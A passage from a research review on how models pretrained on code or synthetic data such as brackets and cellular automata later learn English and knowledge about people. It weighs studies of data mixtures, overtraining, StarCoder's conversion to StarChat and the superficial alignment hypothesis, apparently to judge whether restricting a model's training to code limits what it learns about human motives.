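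### Brackets and automata before English

More recent studies let the whole model keep learning, so they can measure how much less English it needs after training on abstract data first. Hu and colleagues found a 33% saving at one billion parameters after training on about 30 million tokens of brackets, so each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of English.

Hu and colleagues compared four artificial languages in a smaller model. Training on brackets that can cross, as in `([{])}`, helped most, followed by strictly nested brackets. Both helped more than an equal amount of extra English. Random strings made the model worse at predicting English. So did a language in which every string repeats itself, such as `123123`, so practice at copying is not enough by itself.

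They also tested grammar using pairs of sentences such as "Only Bill would ever complain" and "Even Bill would ever complain", of which only the first is grammatical. The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. All four artificial languages, even the copying one, improved the average score, while extra English didn't. However, scores on some kinds of grammar fell.

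To see why brackets help, Hu and colleagues identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for brackets. They then trained the model on English and disabled the other half. The model predicted English better than it did with a random half disabled, so it was still using the heads it had developed for brackets. It did worse than with all its heads active, so it had also learned to use other heads for English.

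In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced the brackets with moving patterns on a grid. Each of the grid's 144 cells is in one of ten states, and a rule updates every cell according to its neighbours. Each sequence has a different, randomly generated rule, so the model has to work out the rule from the first few grids to predict the rest. After training on 164 million tokens of these patterns, models had 22 times as many of the copying heads described above as untrained models. Models with up to three billion parameters then learned from ordinary text up to 1.6 times as fast, and at the two largest sizes their final perplexity was 4 to 6% lower. That is a drop of at most about 0.06 in loss, but training first on 1.6 billion tokens of web text instead of the patterns gave a worse result.

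Fairly regular patterns helped models most when they were later trained on code, while more complicated patterns helped most before training on web text. Lee and colleagues used code that standard file compression shrinks to 32% of its original size, but their web text shrinks only to 60 or 70%. Code may therefore prepare models for English less well than its resemblance to grammar suggests.

*Procedural Pretraining* used even simpler data, such as lists of symbols that the model had to sort or remove duplicates from. The 45% reduction in the amount of English needed, mentioned earlier, came from a small model. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, which was also trained on ten times as much English, *Procedural Pretraining* reports a 34% reduction. The larger model's score on the same kind of grammar test rose from 73.2% to 75.5%.

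The two 2026 studies differ on where a model stores what it learns from abstract data. Lee and colleagues found that the attention layers accounted for most of the benefit, and that keeping the other main layers (MLPs) made learning from web text harder. In *Procedural Pretraining*, keeping only the MLPs worked best for English. The model then needed 42% of the usual amount of English text, compared with 55% when it kept all its layers. Attention layers mattered more for code without comments. The studies used different abstract data, which may explain the difference.

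Lee and colleagues hope eventually to train a model entirely on synthetic data and then teach it meaning from a limited, carefully chosen set of texts. Such a model would closely resemble a restricted model that later reads a little about people. So far they have tested only an early version of the idea, in which the largest model read 98 billion tokens of ordinary text after the synthetic data. The result for a small amount of text is still unknown.

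### Keeping track of boxes

*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) tests state tracking in English. Each problem describes the contents of seven boxes and then up to twelve changes. For example, Box 0 contains a car, then someone removes the car and puts in a plane. The model has to predict what each box contains at the end.

If nothing happens to a box, the model can copy its contents from the description. Llama 7B, an early open-weights model from Meta, got 98% of these boxes right but only 4% of those that had changed at least once, so it could hardly track changes.

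Kim and colleagues compared general models with versions trained on much more code. The code versions of Llama 2 with 13 and 70 billion parameters did consistently better on questions about boxes whose contents had changed, and so did the code version of a seven-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. The gains were small for the smallest Llama 2 and Google's Gemma. On many of the harder questions, neither of those two models, with or without the extra code, did better than picking at random from the objects mentioned with each box.

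Extra maths training made little difference. For boxes whose contents had changed, one 34-billion-parameter code model got 45.5% right, and a version with extra maths training got 47.9%. Kim and colleagues warned that some of the maths datasets were far smaller than the code datasets, and that several of the maths models had already trained on code. A model trained only on maths might start with less of this skill than one trained only on code, but the comparison is too uneven to establish that.

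All of these models had been trained on large amounts of ordinary text and could already interpret a sentence about a box. The study shows that training on code can improve how a model uses English it has already learned, but not how quickly a model trained only on code would learn to do the same.

### What the language tests leave out

Better grammar and lower loss don't imply knowledge about people. Hu and colleagues measured loss, grammar and the ability to repeat a list word for word. A model could do well on all three without having learned that people avoid those who have embarrassed them. Sequences of brackets don't contain that fact, so the model has to learn it from human text or infer it from other training data.

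*Procedural Pretraining* comes closest to testing everyday knowledge. It used HellaSwag, a set of questions about how ordinary situations continue. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. The model scored 27.6% without the abstract first stage and 28.3% with it. Both scores are close to guessing, so it is hard to tell from them whether the first stage helped.

Tracking boxes is also easier than tracking beliefs. To predict where Anna will look for her keys, a model needs to track where they were when she left as well as where they are now. It could treat Anna's memory as another box, which Ben's actions don't change while she is away. Training on code could teach a model to keep track of this, but the model would still have to learn that people have memories and act on them.

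Structural transfer could speed up this learning indirectly. A model that can already follow long sentences can use more of its first million tokens of fiction to learn what the characters do and why. The studies don't show how large this benefit is, because a model could need a third less text to learn English in general and still need almost the full amount to learn about motives.

### Tokenizers built for code

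Some features of a restricted model could slow it down when it starts learning from human text, such as its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Developers usually build a tokenizer from a sample of text, giving frequent strings their own tokens and splitting rare ones into pieces. A tokenizer built from code might have single tokens for `return` and a run of eight spaces, but split "jealousy" into four parts. The model would then have to learn what the four parts mean together.

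How a tokenizer splits words also affects how much text fits in a given number of tokens. In a hypothetical case, if an ordinary tokenizer turned a 1,000-word story into 1,300 tokens and a code tokenizer turned it into 2,000, a million tokens would hold about 770 such stories with the ordinary tokenizer and 500 with the code tokenizer. Researchers comparing models with different tokenizers should therefore measure text in words or characters instead of tokens.

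Developers could avoid the splitting by using an ordinary tokenizer from the start. The restricted model would then have a token for "jealousy", but its embedding would still be almost random because the word had hardly ever appeared in training. The LSTMs learned new embeddings for a whole Spanish vocabulary from a large body of Spanish text, but "jealousy" may occur only once or twice in a hundred thousand tokens of fiction.

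These studies don't test the effect on a restricted model. Lee and colleagues and *Procedural Pretraining* both replaced the embeddings before training on text, which removes most of the problem. *Procedural Pretraining* also trained some models on code with a code tokenizer, but it never trained those models on English.

### Too much pretraining

Very long pretraining can also make a model harder to change. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, from different stages of pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. The copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on general tests, although it had been better before fine-tuning. The researchers didn't see this effect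 in a seven-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

One possible explanation is that the weights become more sensitive as pretraining continues, so a change of the same size destroys more of what the model has learned. In tests on small models, adding random noise to the weights did more damage after more pretraining. Fine-tuning in smaller steps reduces the damage, but can also stop the model from learning the new task properly.

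Much of the harm from long pretraining is to old skills, which limits its value as a safeguard, because someone who wanted a restricted model to learn about people might not care if it lost some coding ability. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned small models on six datasets and chose the best step size for each. Long pretraining eventually made the models worse at the new task for two of the datasets, and worse at predicting general web text for four. Neither measure got worse for SIQA, a set of questions about people's motives and reactions in social situations.

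Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, measured more directly how well models learn something new. They trained models with 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, switching every 5 billion tokens. At intervals they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, a language new to it, and recorded how quickly its loss fell. In all but the smallest models, more pretraining at first made Vietnamese easier to learn. Eventually it made Vietnamese harder to learn at every size, though this happened later in larger models.

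Their results fit the formula

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

where P is the number of parameters, leaving out the embeddings, and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks a model can read before its learning starts to slow. For one billion parameters T is about 360, or 1.8 trillion tokens, which is close to where OLMo-1B began to suffer. For seven billion it comes to about 9 trillion tokens. At 100 billion parameters it would be roughly 80 trillion, though that is an extrapolation to a model 300 times larger than any they trained. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues describe the slowdown as relatively small, and the difference between having just studied English and having just studied Japanese was often large enough to hide it.

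The models in both studies learned from ordinary human text, so neither study tests overtraining in a restricted model. Training on code might make weights sensitive earlier or later than training on web text does. Like ossification, the effect would protect a model only in certain conditions, and developers can reduce it. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) repeated the fine-tuning of overtrained models but switched gradually from the old training objective to the new one, which reduced the damage. Mixing some of the original pretraining data into the fine-tuning data also helped. A restricted model that is trained on a little human text while it continues to train on code would be learning from such a mixture.

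## How much ordinary text does a code-trained model need?

The closest evidence on how a code-trained model learns from ordinary text comes from experiments that vary the share of code in pretraining data, and from others that train a model on code first and then on text. These experiments use billions of tokens and mostly test everyday reasoning and trivia, so they give only a rough idea of how much text such a model needs.

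### Replacing English with Python

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) tested code as one way to make up for a shortage of English training text. The researchers trained models with 4.2 billion parameters on 84 billion tokens each. The training data was a shuffled mixture of Python and C4, a cleaned collection of English web pages. The share of Python ranged from 0% to 90% in steps of ten percentage points. At 90% Python, a model still read 8.4 billion tokens of English, about as much as 65,000 novels contain. The researchers trained five models on each mixture, starting from different random weights.

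They then tested the models on 19 language tasks, two of which are mainly about everyday life. In StoryCloze, the model reads a four-sentence story and chooses which of two endings makes sense. In COPA, it reads about an event and chooses the more likely of two causes or effects. For example, it might have to choose whether a man left a party early because he was tired or because he was enjoying himself. Many of the questions depend on what people normally do and why, but neither test checks whether a model can follow someone's false belief.

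Muennighoff and colleagues rescaled the scores so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100. Raising the share of Python from 0% to 90% lowered the score from 59.1 to 35.9 on COPA, from 27.8 to 14.7 on HellaSwag, the test of how ordinary situations continue, and from 61.1 to 51.0 on StoryCloze. The score on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, hardly changed, going from 84.6 to 84.5.

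The researchers list the chance score for StoryCloze as 25%, but the test has only two options, so guessing gets 50%. If they used 25% in the rescaling, a published score of s means an accuracy of 25 + 0.75s, which is about 71% without Python and 63% at 90% Python. The next table converts all four tests to ordinary accuracy.

| Training data | StoryCloze | COPA | HellaSwag | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
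| 84 billion English | 71% | 80% | 46% | 88% |
| 42 billion English, 42 billion Python | 70% | 75% | 45% | 91% |
| 16.8 billion English, 67.2 billion Python | 66% | 70% | 40% | 90% |
| 8.4 billion English, 75.6 billion Python | 63% | 68% | 36% | 88% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |

With a tenth of the English, the model kept 64% of its advantage over guessing on StoryCloze, 61% on COPA and 53% on HellaSwag. Most of the loss came after the share of Python passed 50%. The differences on COPA are imprecise, because the test has only 100 questions and the five models' scores differed by several points.

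The model got worse at everyday situations but not at the science questions in SciQ, which is what the developer of a restricted model would hope for. However, most SciQ questions come with a supporting passage. If the prompts included these passages, a model could often find the answer there without having learned the fact.

Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that developers can fill up to half of a dataset with code without harming performance on language tasks, in effect doubling their data. The smaller models in the study could take less code before their performance dropped. For models with 2.8 billion parameters trained on 55 billion tokens, replacing half of the English with Python lowered accuracy from about 75% to 70% on COPA and from 44% to 41% on HellaSwag.

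### Rereading the same English

These results don't show whether the Python helped with English, because Muennighoff and colleagues did not train a model on the same 8.4 billion tokens of English alone. The 75.6 billion tokens of Python helped if such a model would have scored lower than 63% on StoryCloze, say 58%, and contributed nothing if it would also have scored 63%.

"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" also trained models on repeated English text instead of adding code. One made 14 passes over 6 billion tokens of C4, for the same total of 84 billion. Its accuracy was about 70% on StoryCloze and 74% on COPA (60.1 and 48.7 on the paper's own scale). The model trained on 90% Python had more distinct English in its training data, but its accuracy was only 63% on StoryCloze and 68% on COPA.

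Even repeating 1.9 billion tokens of web text 44 times gave better results than the 90% Python mixture on StoryCloze (65%) and HellaSwag (40%), and about the same on COPA. The Python mixture did much better on SciQ, with 88% against 74%. So for learning about everyday situations, Python was a worse use of computation than repeating the same web pages.

Muennighoff and colleagues also fitted a formula for how much fresh text a repeated dataset is worth:

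D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of times the model rereads them after the first reading, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. For 6 billion tokens read 14 times, R is 13, so

D′ = 6 + 6 × 15 × (1 − e^(−13/15)) ≈ 58 billion tokens.

D′ never exceeds 16 times U, however often the model rereads the data. By this formula, a collection of 100 million tokens, or about 770 novels, could be equivalent to up to 1.6 billion tokens of fresh text. Teaching a restricted model about people might therefore require collecting much less text than the model needs to read.

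The formula may not hold for that use, though, because the researchers fitted it to models that started from random weights and were trained repeatedly on their whole dataset. They mention earlier work in which repeating 0.1% of the training data 100 times made a model significantly worse. A restricted model trained repeatedly on a few novels while it continued to train on code would be closer to that case.

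### Models trained on up to 100% code

Every model in the mixtures above was trained on at least 8.4 billion tokens of web pages. *To Code, or Not to Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025) included a model trained only on code. The researchers, at the AI company Cohere, trained six models with 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each. Code made up 0, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% of the tokens, and the rest was ordinary text, such as web pages, books and Wikipedia. The researchers removed GitHub, where programmers share code, and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange from the ordinary text.

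The "world knowledge" score came from two sets of trivia questions that the model had to answer in its own words. Compared with the model that read no code, the score was 3.4% lower at 25% code, 31% lower at 75% and 86% lower at 100%. The language reasoning score was an average over 11 tests, including StoryCloze, COPA and HellaSwag. It was highest at 25% code, stayed at or above the text-only model's level up to 75%, and was 18.3% below that level at 100%.

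The code-only model may have lost much of its reasoning ability as well as nearly all its knowledge, even though its reasoning score fell by only 18.3%. Most of the reasoning tests are multiple-choice, and guessing would get about 39% right, averaged over the ten with a fixed number of options. A text-only model that the researchers trained for twice as long averaged only 49.0%, and a drop of 18.3% from there would leave about 40%, hardly better than guessing. On the trivia questions, guessing scores close to zero, so a loss of ability causes a much larger percentage drop.

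### Code first, text second

Aryabumi and colleagues also trained a model on 200 billion tokens of code and then on another 200 billion that were 90% ordinary text and 10% code. This is the closest published experiment to taking a restricted model and later training it on text about the world. They compared the model with others of the same size trained on text throughout, or on an equal mixture of text and code for some or all of their training. The table gives the amounts in billions of tokens.

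| Training | Ordinary text | Code | Reasoning | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 0 | 200 | 44.7 | 1.5 |
| Equal mixture, short run | 100 | 100 | 52.0 | 7.4 |
| Equal mixture, full run | 200 | 200 | 51.8 | 8.1 |
| Code, then text | 180 | 220 | 53.3 | 9.5 |
| Equal mixture, then text | 280 | 120 | 53.0 | 9.9 |
| Text only | 400 | 0 | 49.0 | 9.5 |

The model that started with code matched the text-only model on world knowledge after training on less than half as much text, and did 8.8% better on reasoning. It therefore needed at most 180 billion tokens of text, or about 1.4 million novels, to match the text-only model on both measures. The true number could be far smaller, because Aryabumi and colleagues reported scores only at the end of each stage. The model might have caught up after 10 billion tokens of text or only near the end.

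A model trained on an equal mixture of code and text, then on text, is arguably a better unrestricted baseline, since developers normally include some code. The code-first model still scored slightly lower than this one on world knowledge. The paper's main text gives the gap as 21%, but the scores in its appendix, 9.9 and 9.5, imply about 4%. The main text also reports that the two models beat a model trained on the equal mixture throughout by 22.2% and 17.3%. This again implies a gap of about 4%, so the 21% is almost certainly a mistake.

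Starting with code did no lasting harm to the model's ability to learn facts. The model trained on 20 billion fewer tokens of text than the full run on the equal mixture, but it scored 9.5 on world knowledge, while the full run scored 8.1. Training on the text last may have helped, because the model had less time to forget it. This suggests that keeping human text out of a restricted model's training until late doesn't by itself make that text harder to learn.

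The small size of these models may make catching up look easier than it is. They all answered fewer than 10% of the trivia questions correctly, and training on 400 billion tokens of text gave a slightly lower score than training on 280 billion. The scores may have been low because a model with 470 million parameters can store only so many facts. Aryabumi and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with 2.8 billion parameters. At that size, world knowledge scores nearly tripled for every variant, and the models that finished on text still beat the equal mixture on language tasks. They tested no larger model, so the result may not carry over to models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

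The code-first model also lost its lead in reasoning after a "cooldown". This is a short stage, often used at the end of pretraining, in which developers train the model on their best data and make smaller and smaller changes to the weights. Before the cooldown, the code-first model led by 4.3 points on reasoning. After a cooldown of 40 billion tokens, it scored 52.1 on reasoning and 10.3 on world knowledge, while the text-only model scored 54.1 and 11.1. The researchers gave no error margins for these scores, so the reversal could be noise, but it is a reason not to put much weight on the earlier lead.

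### Human text inside the code

The code-first model had read some English before its second stage. A fifth of its code data was markup files, and more than half of the documents in the researchers' markup collection were Markdown, the format programmers use for project descriptions and instructions. A developer of a restricted model might remove these files, so this model had a better start in English than a strictly restricted one would.

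To measure how much such text matters, Aryabumi and colleagues took a model trained only on code from the web and replaced part of its data, keeping the total at 200 billion tokens. Replacing 20% of the code with markup raised the reasoning score by 2.8%. In another version, they replaced 15% of the code with equal parts of GitHub issue threads, Stack Exchange posts and notebooks that combine code with explanations, which raised the score by 6.3%.

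A higher reasoning score in these experiments isn't good evidence that a model has learned about people, because cleaner code can raise the score more than programmers' conversations do. Replacing only 10% of the code with artificially generated Python problems raised it by 9%, and these problems presumably contain much less information about people than the conversations do.

### Keeping the amount of English constant

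If a model scores lower after researchers replace English with code in its training data, it may have read too little English, or the code may have interfered with what it learned from English. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2025) separated these two causes by training models with 374 million parameters in two ways.

In the "competitive" setting, the researchers trained every model on 132 billion tokens, of which 0 to 90% were code. At 90%, only 13.2 billion tokens were English. In the "additive" setting, they trained every model on 132 billion tokens of English and added up to 132 billion tokens of code. For comparison, they also trained models on equally large amounts of English alone. They trained five models for each mixture.

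In one test, Petty and colleagues asked the models general-knowledge questions, such as how many legs horses have. For each setting, they fitted a straight line to accuracy against the share of code. In the competitive setting, the line fell by 8.4 percentage points between no code and 100% code. The line for the additive setting was slightly steeper and would fall by 9.7 points over the same range. But the additive mixtures went only up to 50% code, so the drop within the experiment was about 4.9 points, from a starting level of 24%.

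So code lowered the score even when the models were trained on just as much English. The researchers suggest that a model develops fewer tendencies suited to language when English is a smaller share of its training data. Some of the losses that Muennighoff and Aryabumi found may have the same cause. If so, a restricted model might learn less from a little human text in the middle of a large coding run than from the same text alone.

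The evidence for this is weak, however, because the models did so badly on the test that training on code could not have lowered their scores much. The question about horses has six options, so guessing would be right 17% of the time, and even the best models scored only about 25%.

The models did even worse on the test closest to reasoning about people. In this test, the model reads a short exchange in which one speaker answers a question indirectly, and decides whether the answer means yes or no. For example, one speaker asks "But aren't you afraid?" and the other replies that sharks never attack anybody. To see that this means no, the model has to work out why the speaker brought up sharks. Accuracy was around 52% whatever the mixture, and guessing would get 50%. Models of this size could hardly do the task, so the results don't show whether code helps or hurts.

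In a grammar task, the researchers fine-tuned the models to turn active sentences into passive ones, then tested them on unfamiliar combinations of words. Accuracy fell by about 13 points over the range tested as they added code to a constant amount of English. But it also fell when they added more English instead, so at least part of the decline probably came from longer training.

Petty and colleagues also provide some evidence about learning speed. They fine-tuned their models for 10,000 steps on this grammar task and on two tasks of translating English sentences into logical notation, and saved the results every 1,000 steps. Models trained on more code did not reach their final accuracy any sooner. But all the models approached that level early in fine-tuning, so the results could miss a difference within the first 1,000 steps. Every model had also already trained on at least 13 billion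 tokens of English, so the result doesn't show how quickly a model would learn its first English.

### How long does the head start last?

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) studied that earlier stage in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*. They trained each model on one of four kinds of material before English, including code and the nested brackets and grid patterns described earlier. Acyr Locatelli of Cohere co-authored both *To Code, or Not to Code?* and this study.

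When training on code reduced the training time left for English, the models never did better than models trained on English throughout. This held when English text was scarce, when it was plentiful, and in a long run that trained an 881-million-parameter model on 50 billion tokens. When code was added to the full amount of English training, it helped models trained on only a little English, but the benefit had disappeared by 1 billion tokens.

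The second way of counting matters for a restricted model, because its developers train it on code anyway. On this evidence, code gives such a model a head start in English, but only for roughly the first billion tokens of English. A leak of a few million or a few hundred million tokens would fall within that range. Above it, the model would learn about as fast as one never trained on code.

Stern and colleagues also found that models forgot what they had learned in the first stage as they trained on English, which is one reason the benefit might fade. Mixing the first-stage material in throughout training prevented the forgetting but didn't significantly improve performance on English.

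Their results agree with Muennighoff's on rereading. With only 100 million tokens of English, training on it repeatedly gave a lower loss than starting with any of the other materials. The results fit less well with the studies described earlier, in which training first on brackets or grid patterns still reduced the amount of English needed well beyond 1 billion tokens. They also seem to conflict with the code-first model that was ahead on reasoning after 180 billion tokens of text. That model's training differed in several ways, including a first stage as long as the second, and it lost its lead in the cooldown. Until someone repeats these experiments with the same models and tests, it isn't safe to assume that an early advantage from code lasts.

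### Questions about people

Most studies of how much code to include in training data look for the mixture with the best average score across many tests, and that average can hide changes in knowledge about people. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), for example, pooled results from existing models and put the best share for language reasoning at 15 to 25% code. A model trained only on code or science would be far outside that range.

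*The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared models trained on nine mixtures containing 25, 35 or 45% code and reported each test separately. At 1 billion parameters, more code went with lower accuracy on HellaSwag (a correlation of −0.94) and on PIQA, a test of practical knowledge about objects (−0.77). More code went with slightly higher accuracy on SIQA, the questions about people's motives and reactions (0.51).

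If the SIQA result is right, adding code makes a model worse at predicting how ordinary activities unfold before it makes it worse at answering questions about people. But with only nine mixtures, a correlation of 0.51 could easily arise by chance, while one of −0.94 is very unlikely to. The models were also trained on plenty of ordinary text, since code never made up more than 45% of their data.

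Petty and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Julian Coda-Forno and others tested existing language models on tasks from cognitive psychology. Models that had trained on code did no better than the others. But the models differed in many ways besides their training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of code.

Nobody seems to have published SIQA scores for a model before and after it switches from code to ordinary text. Aryabumi and colleagues tested models trained on anywhere from 0% to 100% code, and SIQA was one of their reasoning tests, but they reported only the average across all 11 tests.

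## How much can a small fine-tuning set teach?

Developers have turned code-trained models into conversational assistants with a few thousand example dialogues, far less text than the billions of tokens in the experiments above. If those dialogues taught the models how people talk and think, a small leak of human text could undo the effect of restricting a model to code or science. But the models may have already learned most of this from the English mixed in with their code. In that case, the conversions are poor evidence about a model trained on very little English.

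### From StarCoder to StarChat

StarCoder is a code model with 15.5 billion parameters from BigCode, an open research collaboration that Hugging Face helps run. In May 2023 Hugging Face released StarChat, a version fine-tuned for conversation. Tunstall, Lambert and colleagues described the work in a blog post, *Creating a Coding Assistant with StarCoder* (2023).

StarChat was fine-tuned on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations in which volunteers took turns playing the user and the assistant. The English portion had 19,034 dialogues for training and 2,115 for testing. If the training dialogues averaged 500 tokens, that is about 9.5 million tokens, or 73 novels' worth. Some of the dialogues had nothing to do with programming. The first opens with the question of whether a society without law is imaginable, then moves on to religion, conscience and the corruption of all-powerful leaders.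 According to a reply in *Question about Fine-Tuning Model for Dialogue*, a forum thread, StarChat also trained on a second dataset, Dolly, which has about 15,000 examples.

The evaluation had little to do with people. Tunstall and colleagues ran four standard tests, including HellaSwag, and reported that fine-tuning improved the results, but that the gains didn't reflect the model's ability to converse. They then used ChatGPT to help write 115 prompts, mostly about Python. Three quarters asked for code and the rest asked for feedback on faulty code. OpenAI's models graded the answers from 1 to 8, and StarChat beat the base model (the model before fine-tuning) 95.6% of the time. The grading was not very reliable. In one example, the base model failed to finish the task and StarChat succeeded, but ChatGPT gave the base model 8 and StarChat 7. GPT-4 gave them 4 and 7.

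Tunstall and colleagues also got the base model to hold a conversation without any fine-tuning, using a long prompt that described a helpful assistant and gave some sample dialogues. The prompt changed none of the weights, so the model must already have been able to continue a conversation in English. The researchers suggested that it had learned this from GitHub issues.

### The English in StarCoder's training data

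Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023) estimate in *StarCoder* that natural language made up roughly 20% of the trillion tokens used to train the base model, or about 200 billion tokens. Cohere's much smaller code-first model had matched a text-only one after slightly less ordinary text, 180 billion tokens. The next table lists the sources with the most English. The shares are measured by file size, so the token counts are approximate.

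| Source | Share of data | Tokens read in training |
|---|---|---|
| Markdown files | 9.8% | 98 billion |
| GitHub issues | 7.1% | 71 billion |
| Commits | 4.2% | 42 billion |
| HTML pages | 3.8% | 38 billion |
| Notebooks | 1.7% | 17 billion |

Commits, which pair a program change with a short message explaining it, are mostly code, and so are many notebooks. Stanford CRFM's *BigCode/HuggingFace/ServiceNow* lists the whole dataset at about 250 billion tokens, so the model read it about four times.

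The issue threads are the most similar to StarChat's dialogues. Li and colleagues removed bot messages and non-English threads, and mostly kept threads with at least two participants, which left about 30.9 million. They replaced usernames with numbers, so the model could still track who was answering whom. If StarChat's dialogues total about 9.5 million tokens, as estimated, the base model had already read over 7,000 times that much text from these threads.

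The base model had also learned some general knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, it scored 34.2%, where guessing gets 25%. LLaMA 7B, a general model half its size, scored 35.1%. On questions about a passage of text, the base model scored 0.67 out of 1 and LLaMA 7B scored 0.71.

### Explaining code in English

In *OctoPack*, Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured a larger change in the same base model. In one of their tests, a model explains a short program in English and then rewrites the program from that explanation alone. The score is the percentage of rewritten programs that work. StarCoder scored 0.0 in all six programming languages. After fine-tuning on 5,000 commits and 8,587 OpenAssistant dialogues, it averaged 24.5 across the six and scored 35.1 in Python. GPT-4 averaged 52.1.

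StarCoder scored zero because it answered with more code when asked for an explanation, and the researchers disqualified any model that gave no explanation in its first ten Python answers. The score doesn't mean that StarCoder couldn't explain code. Fine-tuning on about 5,000 examples whose answers were all code didn't fix the missing explanations. The model needed examples with answers in English, which suggests that it mainly had to learn when to write English.

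The *OctoPack* results also depended on StarCoder's pretraining data. The fine-tuned model generally did best in Python, Java and JavaScript, which together made up about 30% of that data, and worst in Rust, which made up 1.2%. If the same applies to knowledge about people, a few thousand dialogues would help a model most with subjects that were already common in its pretraining data.

### Science-trained models and newer code models

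The nearest equivalent for science is GALPACA. Hugging Face's *GALPACA 6.7B (standard)* describes it as a version of Galactica, Meta's science-trained model, fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions and answers that an OpenAI model wrote. Nobody seems to have published a test of what the fine-tuning added.

Galactica could already do a good deal with ordinary language. *Galactica* (2022) reports results on 57 tasks, most of them not about science, such as spotting anachronisms and interpreting metaphors. The 30- and 120-billion-parameter versions beat larger general models of the time, and the developers credited their carefully chosen data. A model trained on scientific papers may therefore start with much more of the language people use about each other than its subject matter suggests.

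Like StarCoder, newer code models are an imperfect test because their training data included English text. StarChat2, a 2024 successor, scored 7.66 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, according to PromptLayer's *starchat2 15b v01*. But *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports that its base model was trained on issues, documentation and other English text. *Seed-Coder* (2025) comes closer to a restricted model because its developers left out general web data, and they report that its general language understanding is limited. But its training data still included about 100 billion tokens of commits, with their messages and project descriptions. A model trained without any such English and then fine-tuned on dialogues would be a better test, but there seems to be no published example.

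### Teaching or drawing out

Zhou and others proposed in 2023 that fine-tuning draws out existing abilities, an idea called the "superficial alignment hypothesis". They had fine-tuned a LLaMA model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples to make a model called LIMA. In a comparison summarised in *OpenScholar* (2024), people rated LIMA's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Zhou and others concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style and format to use.

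Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, called the hypothesis an over-simplification at best. They found that a handful of examples was enough to give a model the right style, but performance on mathematics and on questions that require combining several facts kept improving as they added examples, following a power law. Models could also learn to use knowledge that was not in their pretraining data. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) supports a similar division. Superficial changes to a base model were enough to make its answers safer and less toxic, but it still did worse than a fully fine-tuned model on mathematics problems and on a test of truthfulness.

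Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that neither side had precisely defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". Some supporters of the hypothesis stressed how few examples a model needs, and others how few weights have to change. Some critics assumed that if a model already had an ability, its performance would stop improving after very little fine-tuning. The paper bases its own definition on algorithmic information theory, which measures a task's complexity by the length of the shortest program that can do it. A pretrained model can make that program much shorter, because most of what the task requires is already in the weights.

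StarChat fits the drawing-out account better. Its base model could converse from a prompt alone and had been trained on billions of tokens of conversation. The second version, StarChat-β, also quickly stopped benefiting from its training dialogues. Hugging Face's *starchat beta* gives the model's loss on unseen dialogues as 1.286 after one pass through the training set, 1.262 after two and 1.472 after nearly six. Meanwhile, its loss on the training dialogues fell from 1.53 to 0.57, so after the second pass it was mostly memorising them. But this version is weaker evidence about code models because its base had extra training on English web text.

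To test whether fine-tuning teaches a model about people or draws out what it learned in pretraining, researchers could pretrain one code model on StarCoder's mixture and another on the same data without the issues, Markdown, commit messages and comments. They would then fine-tune one copy of each model on ordinary dialogues and another on the same number of dialogues that only explain code in English, and test all four copies on questions about people's motives, such as those in SIQA. Suppose the model pretrained on the full mixture improved from 40% to 55% with the code dialogues and to 56% with the ordinary ones. Nearly all of the improvement would then have come from what the model had already learned, because the code dialogues contained almost nothing about motives. If the model pretrained on the reduced data improved only with the ordinary dialogues, they must have taught it something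 about people.

### How weights take in facts

If a fact was missing from a model's earlier training data, the model has to learn it from the fine-tuning set, and training on it once is rarely enough. Each time the model trains on "Okafor works for the tax office", its weights shift slightly, making "tax office" more likely after "Okafor works for the". Training on other text can then undo part of that change.

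In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang and others added passages about invented subjects to the training data of the open model OLMo. Each time the model trained on a passage, it gave the facts in it a higher probability, but this gain faded as training continued. The gain faded faster when the model saw exact copies of a passage than when it saw rewordings. Chang and others argued that a model may never learn a fact if its appearances are too far apart, because it forgets each one before the next. A few facts about people scattered through a trillion tokens of code might therefore have little lasting effect.

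The number of exposures a fact needs varies. In experiments with invented biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li reported in 2024 that models could store about two bits of knowledge per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, but only about one bit after 100. These models started from random weights and were tested at the limit of their capacity, so a large pretrained model with unused capacity may need fewer exposures.

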